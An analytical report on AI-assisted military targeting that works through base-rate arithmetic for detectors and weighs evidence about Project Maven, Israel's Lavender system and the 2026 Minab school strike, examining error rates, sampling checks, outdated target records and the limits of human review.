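Even a detector with steady, well-measured error rates can produce mostly false alerts when its targets are rare. Suppose a region contains 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers, and a detector finds 90 per cent of the launchers but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other vehicles. It would produce 90 correct alerts and 495 false ones. These numbers are invented because Maven's false-alarm rate is not public.

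| | Launchers | Other vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alerts, about 15 per cent, are right. The odds that a vehicle is a launcher start at 1 to 99, and an alert multiplies them by 18 (90 per cent divided by 5 per cent), which raises them to 18 to 99.

This detector classifies 95 per cent of the vehicles correctly, which is worse than the 99 per cent a detector would get right by never flagging anything.

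The share of correct alerts also depends on how common launchers are where the military uses the detector. If 1,000 of the 10,000 vehicles were launchers, two-thirds of the alerts would be correct, compared with about 2 per cent if only ten were. A test range with a launcher in every tenth image would therefore make the alerts look far more trustworthy than they would be on an ordinary road.

The same arithmetic supports an argument Manson heard for tolerating weaker algorithms in a naval war. If civilian ships have had time to leave an area and 90 per cent of the remaining vessels are hostile, more than 99 per cent of this detector's alerts will be right. The argument fails if fishing boats stay or the force's own ships are in the area.

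Human review could still leave many false targets. If an analyst checked the 585 alerts, accepting 84 per cent of the real launchers and rejecting 84 per cent of the other vehicles, about 76 launchers and 79 other vehicles would be approved. This calculation uses Bloomberg's figure for soldiers and assumes that it also applies to false alarms. Slightly more than half of the approved targets would be wrong, so the force would need another source of information before it fired.

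The detector still saves a lot of time. At 30 seconds per vehicle, checking all 10,000 would take 83 hours, while checking the 585 alerts takes just under five. The danger is treating an alert as a finding instead of a suggestion about where to look. One officer described approving Maven's detections quickly, one after another: "Accept. Accept. Accept." That would be reasonable if nearly all of them were right, but in this example it would approve 495 vehicles that were not launchers.

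### Scarlet Dragon and the case for Maven

The strongest public evidence for Maven's benefits concerns staffing and speed. The 18th Airborne Corps developed the platform through Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which soldiers find and select targets and eventually fire live rounds at practice targets. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many in the US military consider the 2003 cell the most efficient in the military's history.

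A reduction in staff that large is hard to dismiss, even if the comparison is rough. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one development exercise to study how the military built Maven. They do not define the performance that the 20 people matched or report how many of their targets were correct. The conditions also differed, because the 2003 cell worked in a real war, with an enemy and civilians around its targets. There was no second team of 20 using older tools, so it is unclear how much of the reduction came from Maven and how much from two decades of other improvements.

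Much of the gain may have little to do with computer vision. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven in its early years, told an interviewer that staff used to spend about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If that is roughly right, software that cut the gathering in a 100-hour job from 97 hours to seven would make the job ten times as fast, even if it detected nothing. So Maven could be very useful as a shared map even where its detections are poor.

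Scarlet Dragon also produced some good habits. Developers worked beside soldiers in 90-day cycles of building, testing and feedback. When soldiers noticed that changing weather had made an algorithm less accurate, they worked with the developers to improve it. Operators also sometimes switched algorithms off when accuracy dropped. Probasco calls this justified scepticism. Soldiers can only exercise it if they can tell that the software is failing, which is easier on a practice range, where somebody knows the location of every target.

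Army leaders hoped to use Maven to make 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to strike and which to dismiss. If 20 people split the decisions equally, with one person making each, they would have 72 seconds per decision. CSIS argues that Maven can speed up targeting without loss of rigour because people can check the labels, but this requires enough time to check them and information to check them against.

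Evidence from real operations is more anecdotal. During a raid in Somalia, a model spotted a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. In the war in Ukraine, the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to pass on the locations of Russian equipment, 70 on some days and 267 on one day. Ukraine struck many such targets, but the totals don't measure how many locations were accurate.

Maven's supporters also argue that it saves civilians. After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, one member of the project claimed that they would have lived if the military had put its AI on drone video sooner. That is possible, since a model might notice a child that a tired analyst misses. But the strike did not involve Maven, and the Brennan Center notes that many claims about the effectiveness of military AI remain untested.

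Finding more objects does not by itself protect anyone. During the 2019 raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat said that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed his friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was to treat it as hostile.

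### Airwars' count of deaths in Somalia

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) uses records from Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, to compare US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. The Intercept published the analysis jointly with Airwars, under the headline *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*.

Airwars has tracked alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007. Shabibi used this data to compare the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the results, and the deaths per strike below are calculated from its totals.

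| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher number of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

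The rise in the share of harmful strikes could be due to chance. If the fractions stand for about 9 of the 64 earlier strikes and 32 of the 153 later ones, a gap that large would appear about a quarter of the time even if the underlying rate had not changed.

The rules for strikes also changed. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The general who headed US special operations in Africa at the time told The Intercept (2020) that the burden of proof for targeting someone had changed dramatically. The administration also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised the number of strikes and the harm from each.

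Maven's arrival is weak evidence that it was used. The special operators at the Somali base found the first version useless and disconnected it, so some of the later strikes were probably carried out without it. The Pentagon does not disclose which strikes used the software. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and that it is nearly impossible to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

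Shabibi's narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm in Somalia, is sound. It doesn't show that Maven failed to reduce harm, because the looser rules could have hidden an improvement. Maven could also have made each strike safer while raising total deaths. For example, if software halves the deaths per strike but helps a force strike four times as often, twice as many people die.

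Splitting the record at March 2017 as well as December would help, since the "before" period includes about nine months under the looser rules. A comparison with another country where the rules changed but Maven was absent would help more. Extending the study to recent years would be harder. According to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026), US Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, though it announced at least 104 strikes in Somalia in the first eleven months of 2026.

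The Pentagon could make a much better comparison from its own records. People familiar with Maven told Manson that it tags every piece of data, so investigators could trace which detections led to which strikes. They could then compare strikes that began with a Maven detection to similar strikes, made under the same rules and in the same months, that began with a human observer.

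## Lavender: a target list checked by sampling

Lavender, an Israeli system, reportedly marked people in Gaza by scoring how closely their data resembled that of known militants. The journalist Yuval Abraham made it public in *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister site, Local Call. He relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war that followed Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies much of what they told him.

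The officers also said the army had tested Lavender by checking a random sample of several hundred names by hand, and had found about 90 per cent of them correct.

### What the officers described

Lavender drew on mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Developers gave it data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and the software looked for the same characteristics in everyone else. Nearly every resident received a score from 1 to 100. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, suggests inputs for such a system: sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months, and changing address often. The book does not name Lavender, so Lavender may not have used these inputs.

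Woodcock and Rehak (2026), in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, identify the method as positive-unlabeled learning. Developers train the model on a few confirmed militants and many people whose status nobody has established. Because the training data contains no confirmed civilians, developers cannot simply count how often the model wrongly marks a civilian as a militant. A score of 80 also does not mean an 80 per cent probability unless somebody has checked the calibration. Woodcock, a legal researcher, and Rehak, a computer scientist, base their account of Lavender's data on journalism, not on access to the system.

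Officers chose a threshold, and everyone who scored above it became a potential target. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said the list peaked at 37,000 people, or 1.6 per cent of the population, but that its length kept changing with the threshold. When targets ran short, he said, the army attacked at a lower threshold.

Before the war, there were only a few dozen such targets, all senior, and officers investigated each one at length. After 7 October the army made every member of Hamas's armed wing a target, whatever his rank. About two weeks into the war, after the sample showed 90 per cent accuracy, the army reportedly let officers adopt Lavender's list without examining the intelligence behind each name.

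B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, just long enough to confirm that the target was a man, because the armed wings have no women. At that rate, checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours, compared with 18,500 hours at half an hour each. The check could reveal that a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not that he had given it to his son or brother. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes came from phones passed to other men.

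Other software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked man came home, so that aircraft could bomb the house. Two officers said the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

The officers disagreed on the timing. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, which would mean it ended about when the army approved the list. Another said tens of thousands of names went into the tracking software some weeks later. Even if every officer was honest, their accounts are not enough to establish how many people died because Lavender had marked them.

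### The IDF's account

The IDF told The Guardian that it has no AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. The Guardian printed the full reply in *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). In the opening line, the IDF calls some of the claims "baseless in fact".

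A longer description from the IDF (2024, updated October 2026) sets out the steps its rules require. Lavender organises information about members of armed groups, and staff regularly update and verify the data. An analyst may not identify someone as a target only because he appears in Lavender, but must assess the intelligence and conclude that he belongs to an armed group or takes a direct part in hostilities. An authorised intelligence officer must then approve the target. Specialists from other fields give their views before an operational commander decides whether to strike. Each strike needs its own assessment of the military advantage and the expected harm to civilians. The IDF argues that tools like Lavender make analysts better informed and less likely to err.

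A database could well do that, for example by showing an analyst that two men share a name. But the IDF's description gives no error rate and does not mention a sample or a threshold.

Both accounts could be partly true, because the IDF mostly describes its rules and the officers describe what they did under pressure to produce targets. The IDF's statement that no system tries to predict who is a terrorist is harder to reconcile with other evidence. +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a tool that ranked people by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said. He stressed that people make the final decisions, and he may have been describing a tool other than Lavender.

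Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The main disagreement is therefore whether an analyst really examined the evidence on each person. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports unless the IDF opens its systems to them.

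The 90 per cent figure appeared in +972, The Guardian and Ynet, but all three reports may rely on the same few officers. Ynet, an Israeli news site, took the figure from The Guardian, and Fortune reported at the time that +972 had shared its sources' accounts with The Guardian.

### What 90 per cent correct means

A random sample of a few hundred names can estimate the average quality of a very long list. The officers gave no exact size, but if reviewers found 30 errors among 300 names, the error rate is 10 per cent and the 95 per cent margin of error is:

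1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 300) = 0.034, or 3.4 percentage points

The true rate would then probably lie between 6.6 and 13.4 per cent. On a list of 37,000 people, a 10 per cent error rate means 3,700 errors, and the range is about 2,400 to 5,000. With a sample of 900 names and the same share of errors, the margin of error would shrink to 2 percentage points.

A sample estimates how many names are wrong but not which ones. As one officer described the army's reasoning, even if you don't know that the machine is right about a person, "you know that statistically it's fine". But the IDF's own rules require an analyst to identify each target individually, which an average cannot do. By the officers' account, the army used the sample result to justify checking less, although an expected 3,700 errors would have been a good reason to check every name more carefully.

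Some of them defended this. B. trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and another officer said that in war there is no time to investigate every junior militant. B.'s argument has some merit, since grieving and exhausted analysts make mistakes too. But supporting it would require comparing Lavender's error rate with that of analysts working through the same names by hand, and nobody has published that comparison.

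The error rate also leaves out most of the people at risk. Suppose a strike kills a marked man and ten civilian relatives who are at home with him. This counts as one error if he was a civilian and none if he was a militant, even though the ten relatives died in either case.

### What the sample could not show

The accuracy of a check like this depends on the reviewers' judgments. Reviewers who relied on the same phone records as the model would miss a phone that had changed hands. If they recognised only half of the wrong names, a measured error rate of 10 per cent would mean a true rate of 20 per cent, or 7,400 people. If they instead caught every wrong name but also rejected one militant in twenty, the same measured rate would mean a true rate of about 5 per cent. The IDF could have tested the reviewers by giving them evidence the model had not used, and by mixing in people the model had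 not marked, so that they could not assume every name was a militant's.

The definition of "correct" matters as much. According to Abraham, the sample measured affiliation with Hamas, which also governed Gaza and employed police and rescue workers. But elsewhere he treats the remaining 10 per cent as people outside Hamas's armed wing. Under the looser definition, a police officer could count as a correct identification without meeting the IDF's legal definition of a target. The model may have been trained on a similarly loose definition. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training examples of "Hamas operatives" included civil defence workers.

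Lowering the threshold changes the list, so the old error rate no longer applies. People with lower scores resemble known militants less, and because most people in Gaza are civilians, a small step down can add a lot of them. In this invented example, reviewers sample the list before the army lowers the threshold:

| | People marked | Wrongly marked | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the original threshold | 20,000 | 2,000 | 10% |
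| Added by lowering it | 17,000 | 6,800 | 40% |
| Whole list | 37,000 | 8,800 | 24% |

An officer who still quoted 90 per cent would be describing an earlier version of the list. B. said that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the machine began to produce "all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers". The threshold used for the sample isn't public, so we don't know whether it was the one that produced 37,000 names. If reviewers sampled the longest list and the army later raised the threshold, the error rate probably fell.

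Errors can also cluster in certain groups without changing the average much. The officers named several groups at risk, including militants' relatives, people with the same name and nickname as a militant, and people whose communications resembled a militant's. A group that makes up 2 per cent of the list would appear about six times in a sample of 300. All six could be wrong and the overall error rate could still be 10 per cent. Even if reviewers found no mistakes among the six, the group's true error rate could be as high as 39 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Reviewers would need a separate, larger sample from each group.

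Finally, people's behaviour changes in war. If half of all militants but one civilian in twenty had recently changed address before the war, a militant would be ten times as likely as a civilian to have moved. Once bombing has driven nine in ten people in both groups from their homes, a move is no longer evidence that someone is a militant, but a model trained before the war would still raise a person's score for it. More civilians would then cross the threshold even if nobody lowered it. Phones also became less reliable evidence, because people in Gaza lost them, swapped them or lent them to relatives. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

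A sample from the second week of the war was therefore weak evidence about the second month. Drawing a new sample every week, with separate results for each range of scores, would have caught much of this drift. Checking 300 names for half an hour each would take 150 hours, which is less time than the 20-second checks required for the full list.

### The dispute in 2026

The argument resumed in September 2026, when Abraham and Rachel Szor's documentary *NAZA*, named after a Hebrew military abbreviation for collateral damage, opened at the Venice Film Festival. The directors interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, according to +972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’* (2026). The directors had already published some of the testimony in articles, so the film is not fully independent confirmation of the 2024 report.

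The Reuters report *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* (Balmer, 2026) says officers in the film described AI-assisted targeting based on data from thousands of hacked phones. They said the words "daddy's home", picked up on a child's phone, could be enough to trigger an airstrike. Those words are evidence of where a man is but not of whether he is a militant, so such a strike would depend entirely on the earlier identification.

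The IDF replied that nobody could verify who the witnesses were, and that only people select and approve strikes. Columbia Journalism Review's *Almost no one has seen NAZA* (2026) reports that the IDF's chief of staff has said the army will examine legal action against those involved in the film. That may make the witnesses' identities even harder to check in public.

In October the IDF added specific denials (Ben Kimon, 2026, *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*). It said that its binding directives had never automatically authorised strikes that put a fixed number of civilians at risk, and repeated that Lavender is a database to help analysts, not a list of approved targets.

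The IDF's main criticism is that intelligence staff see only the early stages of targeting. Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, adds that planners, commanders and military lawyers handle the later stages. The Guardian, which produced the film, replied that its witnesses included people involved in operations and final authorisation.

The criticism is fair where intelligence officers describe how commanders approved strikes. It is a much weaker objection to what they say about Lavender, because marking and checking names is intelligence work. The 20 seconds B. described were for checking a target's identity. He said a strike still depended on an assessment of collateral damage, so the full approval took longer. But the planners who choose a bomb or count the people in a house may not check again whether the man inside is a militant,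 and if they don't, they would not catch a mistaken identification.

Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that when officers approve thousands of targets in seconds, a human signature is very little evidence of who is being killed. This inference is reasonable if the officers' account is accurate, and it fits the experiments in which people often deferred to a machine they could not check. The IDF's assurance that a person approves every strike does not answer the argument, because B. was also a person approving targets.

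The IDF may hold the evidence to settle part of the dispute. It says it assesses the results of its strikes, including unintended harm to civilians, and that these assessments have led it to review hundreds of incidents. If it also kept each target's score and the threshold in force that day, it could compare them with what investigators later learned about the dead. It could then calculate an error rate for each threshold and each month of the war, though only for people it had struck.

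## The Minab school strike of 2026

Outsiders can check whether a building is a school more easily than whether a man on Lavender's list belonged to an armed group. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Parents were rushing to collect their children at the time, according to The Washington Post (2026). The building had once been part of a naval base, and the US military's target database still listed it as a military site.

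*A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) called the Minab school strike the deadliest reported strike of the war. The evidence points to a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile that flies to coordinates its operators enter. A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that the school was the intended point of impact, so the missile seems to have worked, and the mistake was in the choice of building.

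Reported counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. Amnesty International USA gives 156, including 120 children, and the UN mission counted 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, by CNN's Cohen, repeats Iranian state media's count of 182, made up of 168 children and 14 adults. In March, *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) gave at least 165, while The Washington Post cited Iranian state media for at least 175. Amnesty's count is probably closer to the truth than 182, because a breakdown that matches Amnesty's total includes 26 teachers, more than the 14 adults in the state media's count.

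### From naval base to school

Satellite images from 2013 show the school building inside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. By October 2016, a wall separated it from the rest of the compound, and the school had its own entrances. A football pitch was visible in 2017, and by 2018 the walls around the yards were pink and blue. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) notes that the school had a website and that Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

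An American analyst also noticed the change and flagged it in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times report. The tool was not linked to the official database that the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry.

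The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites a CNN source who said that a separate surveillance tool had detected the changes but that the findings never reached the database. This may be the same episode as the analyst's note. If not, the US military learned of the school twice and lost the information both times.

The age of the imagery does not fully explain the mistake. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. By then the wall had stood for at least two years, and the pitch was there too. If that date is right, the imagery already showed signs of a school, and whoever used it either missed them or did not ask what the building was now for. A newer picture might not have helped a reviewer who already believed the site was a naval base.

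Early accounts disagreed about what the US military thought it was attacking. One person familiar with the strike told The Washington Post that the military had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target. Another said an arms depot in the same area was a target, but did not know whether the school was hit by mistake or because officials had taken it for the depot. Later reports describe the recorded target as a naval facility or base.

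### The target database and its replacement

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies the US military with intelligence on foreign forces, runs the official target database, MIDB. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates. The Decoder reports that at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. Some US target data for Syria was already 10 or 20 years old in the mid-2010s, and in 2020 congressional auditors pointed to long-standing deficiencies.

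In the Minab case, the most important report was an analyst's note that contradicted an entry in the software. The software never combined the two, so the note got no weight, and a commander looking at the entry would have had no sign of the disagreement.

DIA is replacing MIDB with a system called MARS, but the change is years behind schedule. *BBAI MARS Infrastructure Project Overview* (2023), a contractor's description, says that MARS combines several data streams, adds automatically generated observations to the analysts' own, and lets users decide how much uncertainty to accept.

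MARS might have caught the error, but only if its data streams included the tool that held the 2019 note and the software recognised that "school" and "naval facility" referred to the same building. Aircraft trackers face similar matching problems. The adjustable level of uncertainty is useful to an analyst exploring a question, who can work with doubtful data, but a staff in a hurry to fill a target list could set the level high.

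### Checks before the strike

According to Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, a fixed site like this one would have been a deliberate target, one that staff choose in advance. It was probably on a list that the US military built up over decades and Central Command maintains. Military lawyers usually examine that list, and reviewers look at each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for computer vision to compare old and new images. The sources did not know whether anyone asked for that in Minab.

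These checks overlap less than they seem to, but they can all take the building's entry as given. A lawyer who reads that a building is a naval facility will reasonably conclude that it is a lawful target. A reviewer who compares the building with its entry may confirm only that it is in the right place and still standing. If nobody rechecks the evidence for the entry, three approvals don't make it more reliable.

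Target vetting checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate, but it is optional under US doctrine. According to The Decoder, Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone started the vetting process. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting for the first day of a new campaign. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a neglected career and said that by 2017 he could barely find people for it.

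### The warnings commanders bypassed

CNN reported in July, citing three sources, that the military's platform for developing targets had repeatedly alerted users that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date and needed to be verified again. Senior commanders went ahead anyway. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", because they did not want to delay the target lists much at the start of the war, according to Consortium News' *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026). Analysts could not update everything in time.

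If this is right, it undercuts part of what Albergotti's sources said in March, that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. A warning that the information was outdated would have given them a reason, even if it did not mention a school.

An alert can still be nearly useless if it appears too often. Suppose a list has 1,000 targets, 600 of them trigger an alert because their records are old, and six of those 600 are no longer military. A commander who ignores every alert will be right 99 per cent of the time and will learn from experience that the alerts don't matter. These numbers are invented, because nobody has published how many targets carried an alert.

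The same example suggests that a quick check was feasible. If 20 analysts divided the 600 old records among them and spent 20 minutes on each, looking at a recent image and a public map, they would finish in ten hours. Full vetting, at four hours per target, would take the same analysts ten days of 12-hour shifts. Even if commanders could not wait ten days, they may have had time for the ten-hour check, unless the list was much longer or the staff much smaller.

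The warnings also matter legally. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) called the use of outdated intelligence a failure to take all feasible precautions to protect civilians. In September, the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime and that the United States had acted recklessly. Recklessness means knowingly taking a serious risk, and commanders who override a warning could have known about the risk. But a general warning about old data is weaker evidence of what they knew than a warning about this specific building would be.

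### What part AI played

Critics blamed AI soon after the strike, because the US military had used the Maven Smart System and Anthropic's Claude to help choose targets. Claude and Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder. In March, Democratic lawmakers asked the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had checked it, Common Dreams reported. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said that Congress does not have enough detail to know whether a person always approves strikes, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*. Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know whether or how the military had used its software to select targets in Iran, according to Amnesty International USA.

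The New York Times' *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* quotes officials who thought new technology was unlikely to be the cause and ordinary human error was more likely. Albergotti's sources also blamed the people who build target lists from satellite photographs and other intelligence. They said the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, not fixed sites already on a list. The timing supports their account, because the entry was already out of date when the Pentagon started Project Maven.

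Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because it can take in more images and documents than people can. That may be true if someone asks a model to look. But an analyst had already noticed the change without AI, and the finding did not reach the database or the person approving the strike. Better detection would have helped only if its findings had reached one of them.

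Later reporting gives AI a larger role. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Officials told Bloomberg in September that overreliance on AI had contributed to the strike. These reports are consistent with the March accounts if Maven took the site from the official database. In that case, people made the error and Maven repeated it, possibly in a form that looked like a new finding. An officer who saw both the old database entry and the recommendation might then have counted the same evidence twice.

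A more general argument is that producing targets faster leaves less time to check each one. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote in March that AI can cut work that took hours or days to seconds, as quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. He also wrote that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the US and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI-supported systems largely worked as programmed, but that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

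That argument is weaker for Minab than for a missile launcher that appears on a road and may drive off in an hour. The United States had about a decade to correct this entry, and in 2019 no algorithm was speeding up the work. Speed could still have mattered in the final days. Software that drafts ten times as many targets leaves the same number of analysts with ten times as many to vet. Bloomberg reported that President Trump asked for an overwhelming air assault in the last days of February, which left less time to compile targets. Amnesty points out that the administration had also weakened the offices that work to reduce civilian harm.

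If Maven tags its data as reports describe, investigators could find out whether the site came from the old list, a model or both, which warnings appeared beside it, and how long anyone looked at it before approving the strike.

### The inquiry and what officials have admitted

Most of the public account comes from people who would not give their names. Senior officials have conceded much less on the record.

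| | Named officials | Unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Cooper testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack | A preliminary inquiry found the United States at fault |
| Cause | Trump said "it is possible" that old intelligence or a US mistake led to it | Commanders relied on an outdated record despite warnings |
| AI | Cooper: humans always make the final decision | March: unlikely to be the cause. September: overreliance on it contributed |
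| State of the inquiry | Cooper in May: "coming to an end" | July: Central Command had restricted access to the interviews |

The unnamed sources largely agree, but there may be fewer of them than the number of articles suggests. The New Arab and Consortium News both repeat CNN. The Decoder repeats a Los Angeles Times report that may be Bloomberg's, since the DIA gave its comment to Bloomberg. Some officials may also have spoken to more than one newsroom. The claim that the record was outdated is well supported, because anyone can compare the satellite images. The claim that warnings were bypassed depends on CNN's sources alone.

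Within a week, analysts had finished the first two stages of the military's usual battle damage assessment, which check basics such as whether a strike hit and damaged its intended target. The results indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third stage, DIA usually examines all the relevant imagery and other intelligence, but Cohen's sources said that nobody had ordered this stage by early July. They said that omitting it was unprecedented for such a notable strike. One said the Pentagon was "in damage control", after an earlier DIA assessment of strikes on Iran's nuclear sites had contradicted the president. Hegseth later fired DIA's director.

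A US official gave Cohen another explanation, which was that the Pentagon had opened an independent inquiry meant to replace the third stage and exclude any agency that might have played a part in the strike. This is reasonable, because DIA runs the database at the centre of the case and would have been investigating itself. But it does not explain why Central Command would keep the interviews from officers who were still launching strikes and could have used them to avoid another mistake.

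Lawmakers said a general from outside Central Command led that inquiry and submitted a first version in April. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reported that Cooper said in May the investigation was nearly over. In July the Defense Department still called it "ongoing". The official who spoke to Cohen blamed the delay on failures that went back years and involved several layers of the military. About two dozen Democratic senators demanded the findings, while Trump said he did not think there could be a conclusive report. The Pentagon had not published the inquiry by 23 October, and EconoTimes described the role of AI as unresolved.

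In September several outlets described the strike as a "cascade of preventable failures", a phrase from officials quoted by Bloomberg on 18 September, not from a published finding of the inquiry. The officials listed gaps in the information about the site, cuts in staff who protect civilians, and too much reliance on AI. The list is plausible but unranked, and only the first cause has much public evidence behind it.

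Two days earlier, witnesses had told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). This was probably the hearing announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. Its five witnesses came from human rights groups, research institutes and a university. None represented the Pentagon, so the hearing was more useful for debating policy than for learning what had happened in Minab. One witness, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, later told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory.

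### Would the proposed fixes have worked?

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command also uses more public information and has tightened its reviews before strikes. But Maven still cannot correct the official database. An analyst who learns from Maven that a building is a school must make sure someone corrects the entry, or the next user may start from the same error.

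Some targeting experts want software to compare every target with public services such as Google Maps. This would address the Minab error because a public map does not depend on the military's own records. Suppose the check catches five of the six changed buildings in the list of 1,000 and wrongly flags 50 others. Analysts would have 55 targets to examine instead of 600, about 18 hours of work at 20 minutes each, but the check would still miss one school or clinic. Public maps are also patchy in poor or closed countries, and an enemy could label a barracks as a school. The risk of false labels is tolerable if analysts look more closely at flagged targets instead of the software removing them automatically.

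Another option is to give records an expiry date. If 0.5 per cent of buildings change their use each year, about 5 per cent of ten-year-old records will be wrong, compared with 0.5 per cent of those a year old. The expiry date should depend on the newest evidence of how the building is used, not on the last review. Staff reviewed the Minab building several times, and if each review had reset the date, the entry would have looked current on the day of the strike.

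If expiry dates only triggered an alert, commanders could ignore it, and a staff that ran out of time would strike the target anyway. A stronger rule would have the software block an expired target from going for approval until someone attached new evidence, so a staff short of time would leave it off the list. Waiting a day usually matters little for a fixed naval building in a planned attack, but delay can be much more dangerous when a launcher is about to fire. A workable rule would treat the two differently, perhaps by letting a senior officer lift the block in an emergency and recording the officer's name and reason.

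People can get around a block, too. A tired analyst might attach any recent photograph to clear it, and if it stopped 600 of 1,000 targets, commanders would be under great pressure to switch it off. Testers could measure this before a war by putting 50 buildings known to have changed use into a realistic target list, giving a staff one night to prepare it, and counting how many reach the approved list under an alert and under a block. The trial would also show how often the staff attached evidence without reading it.

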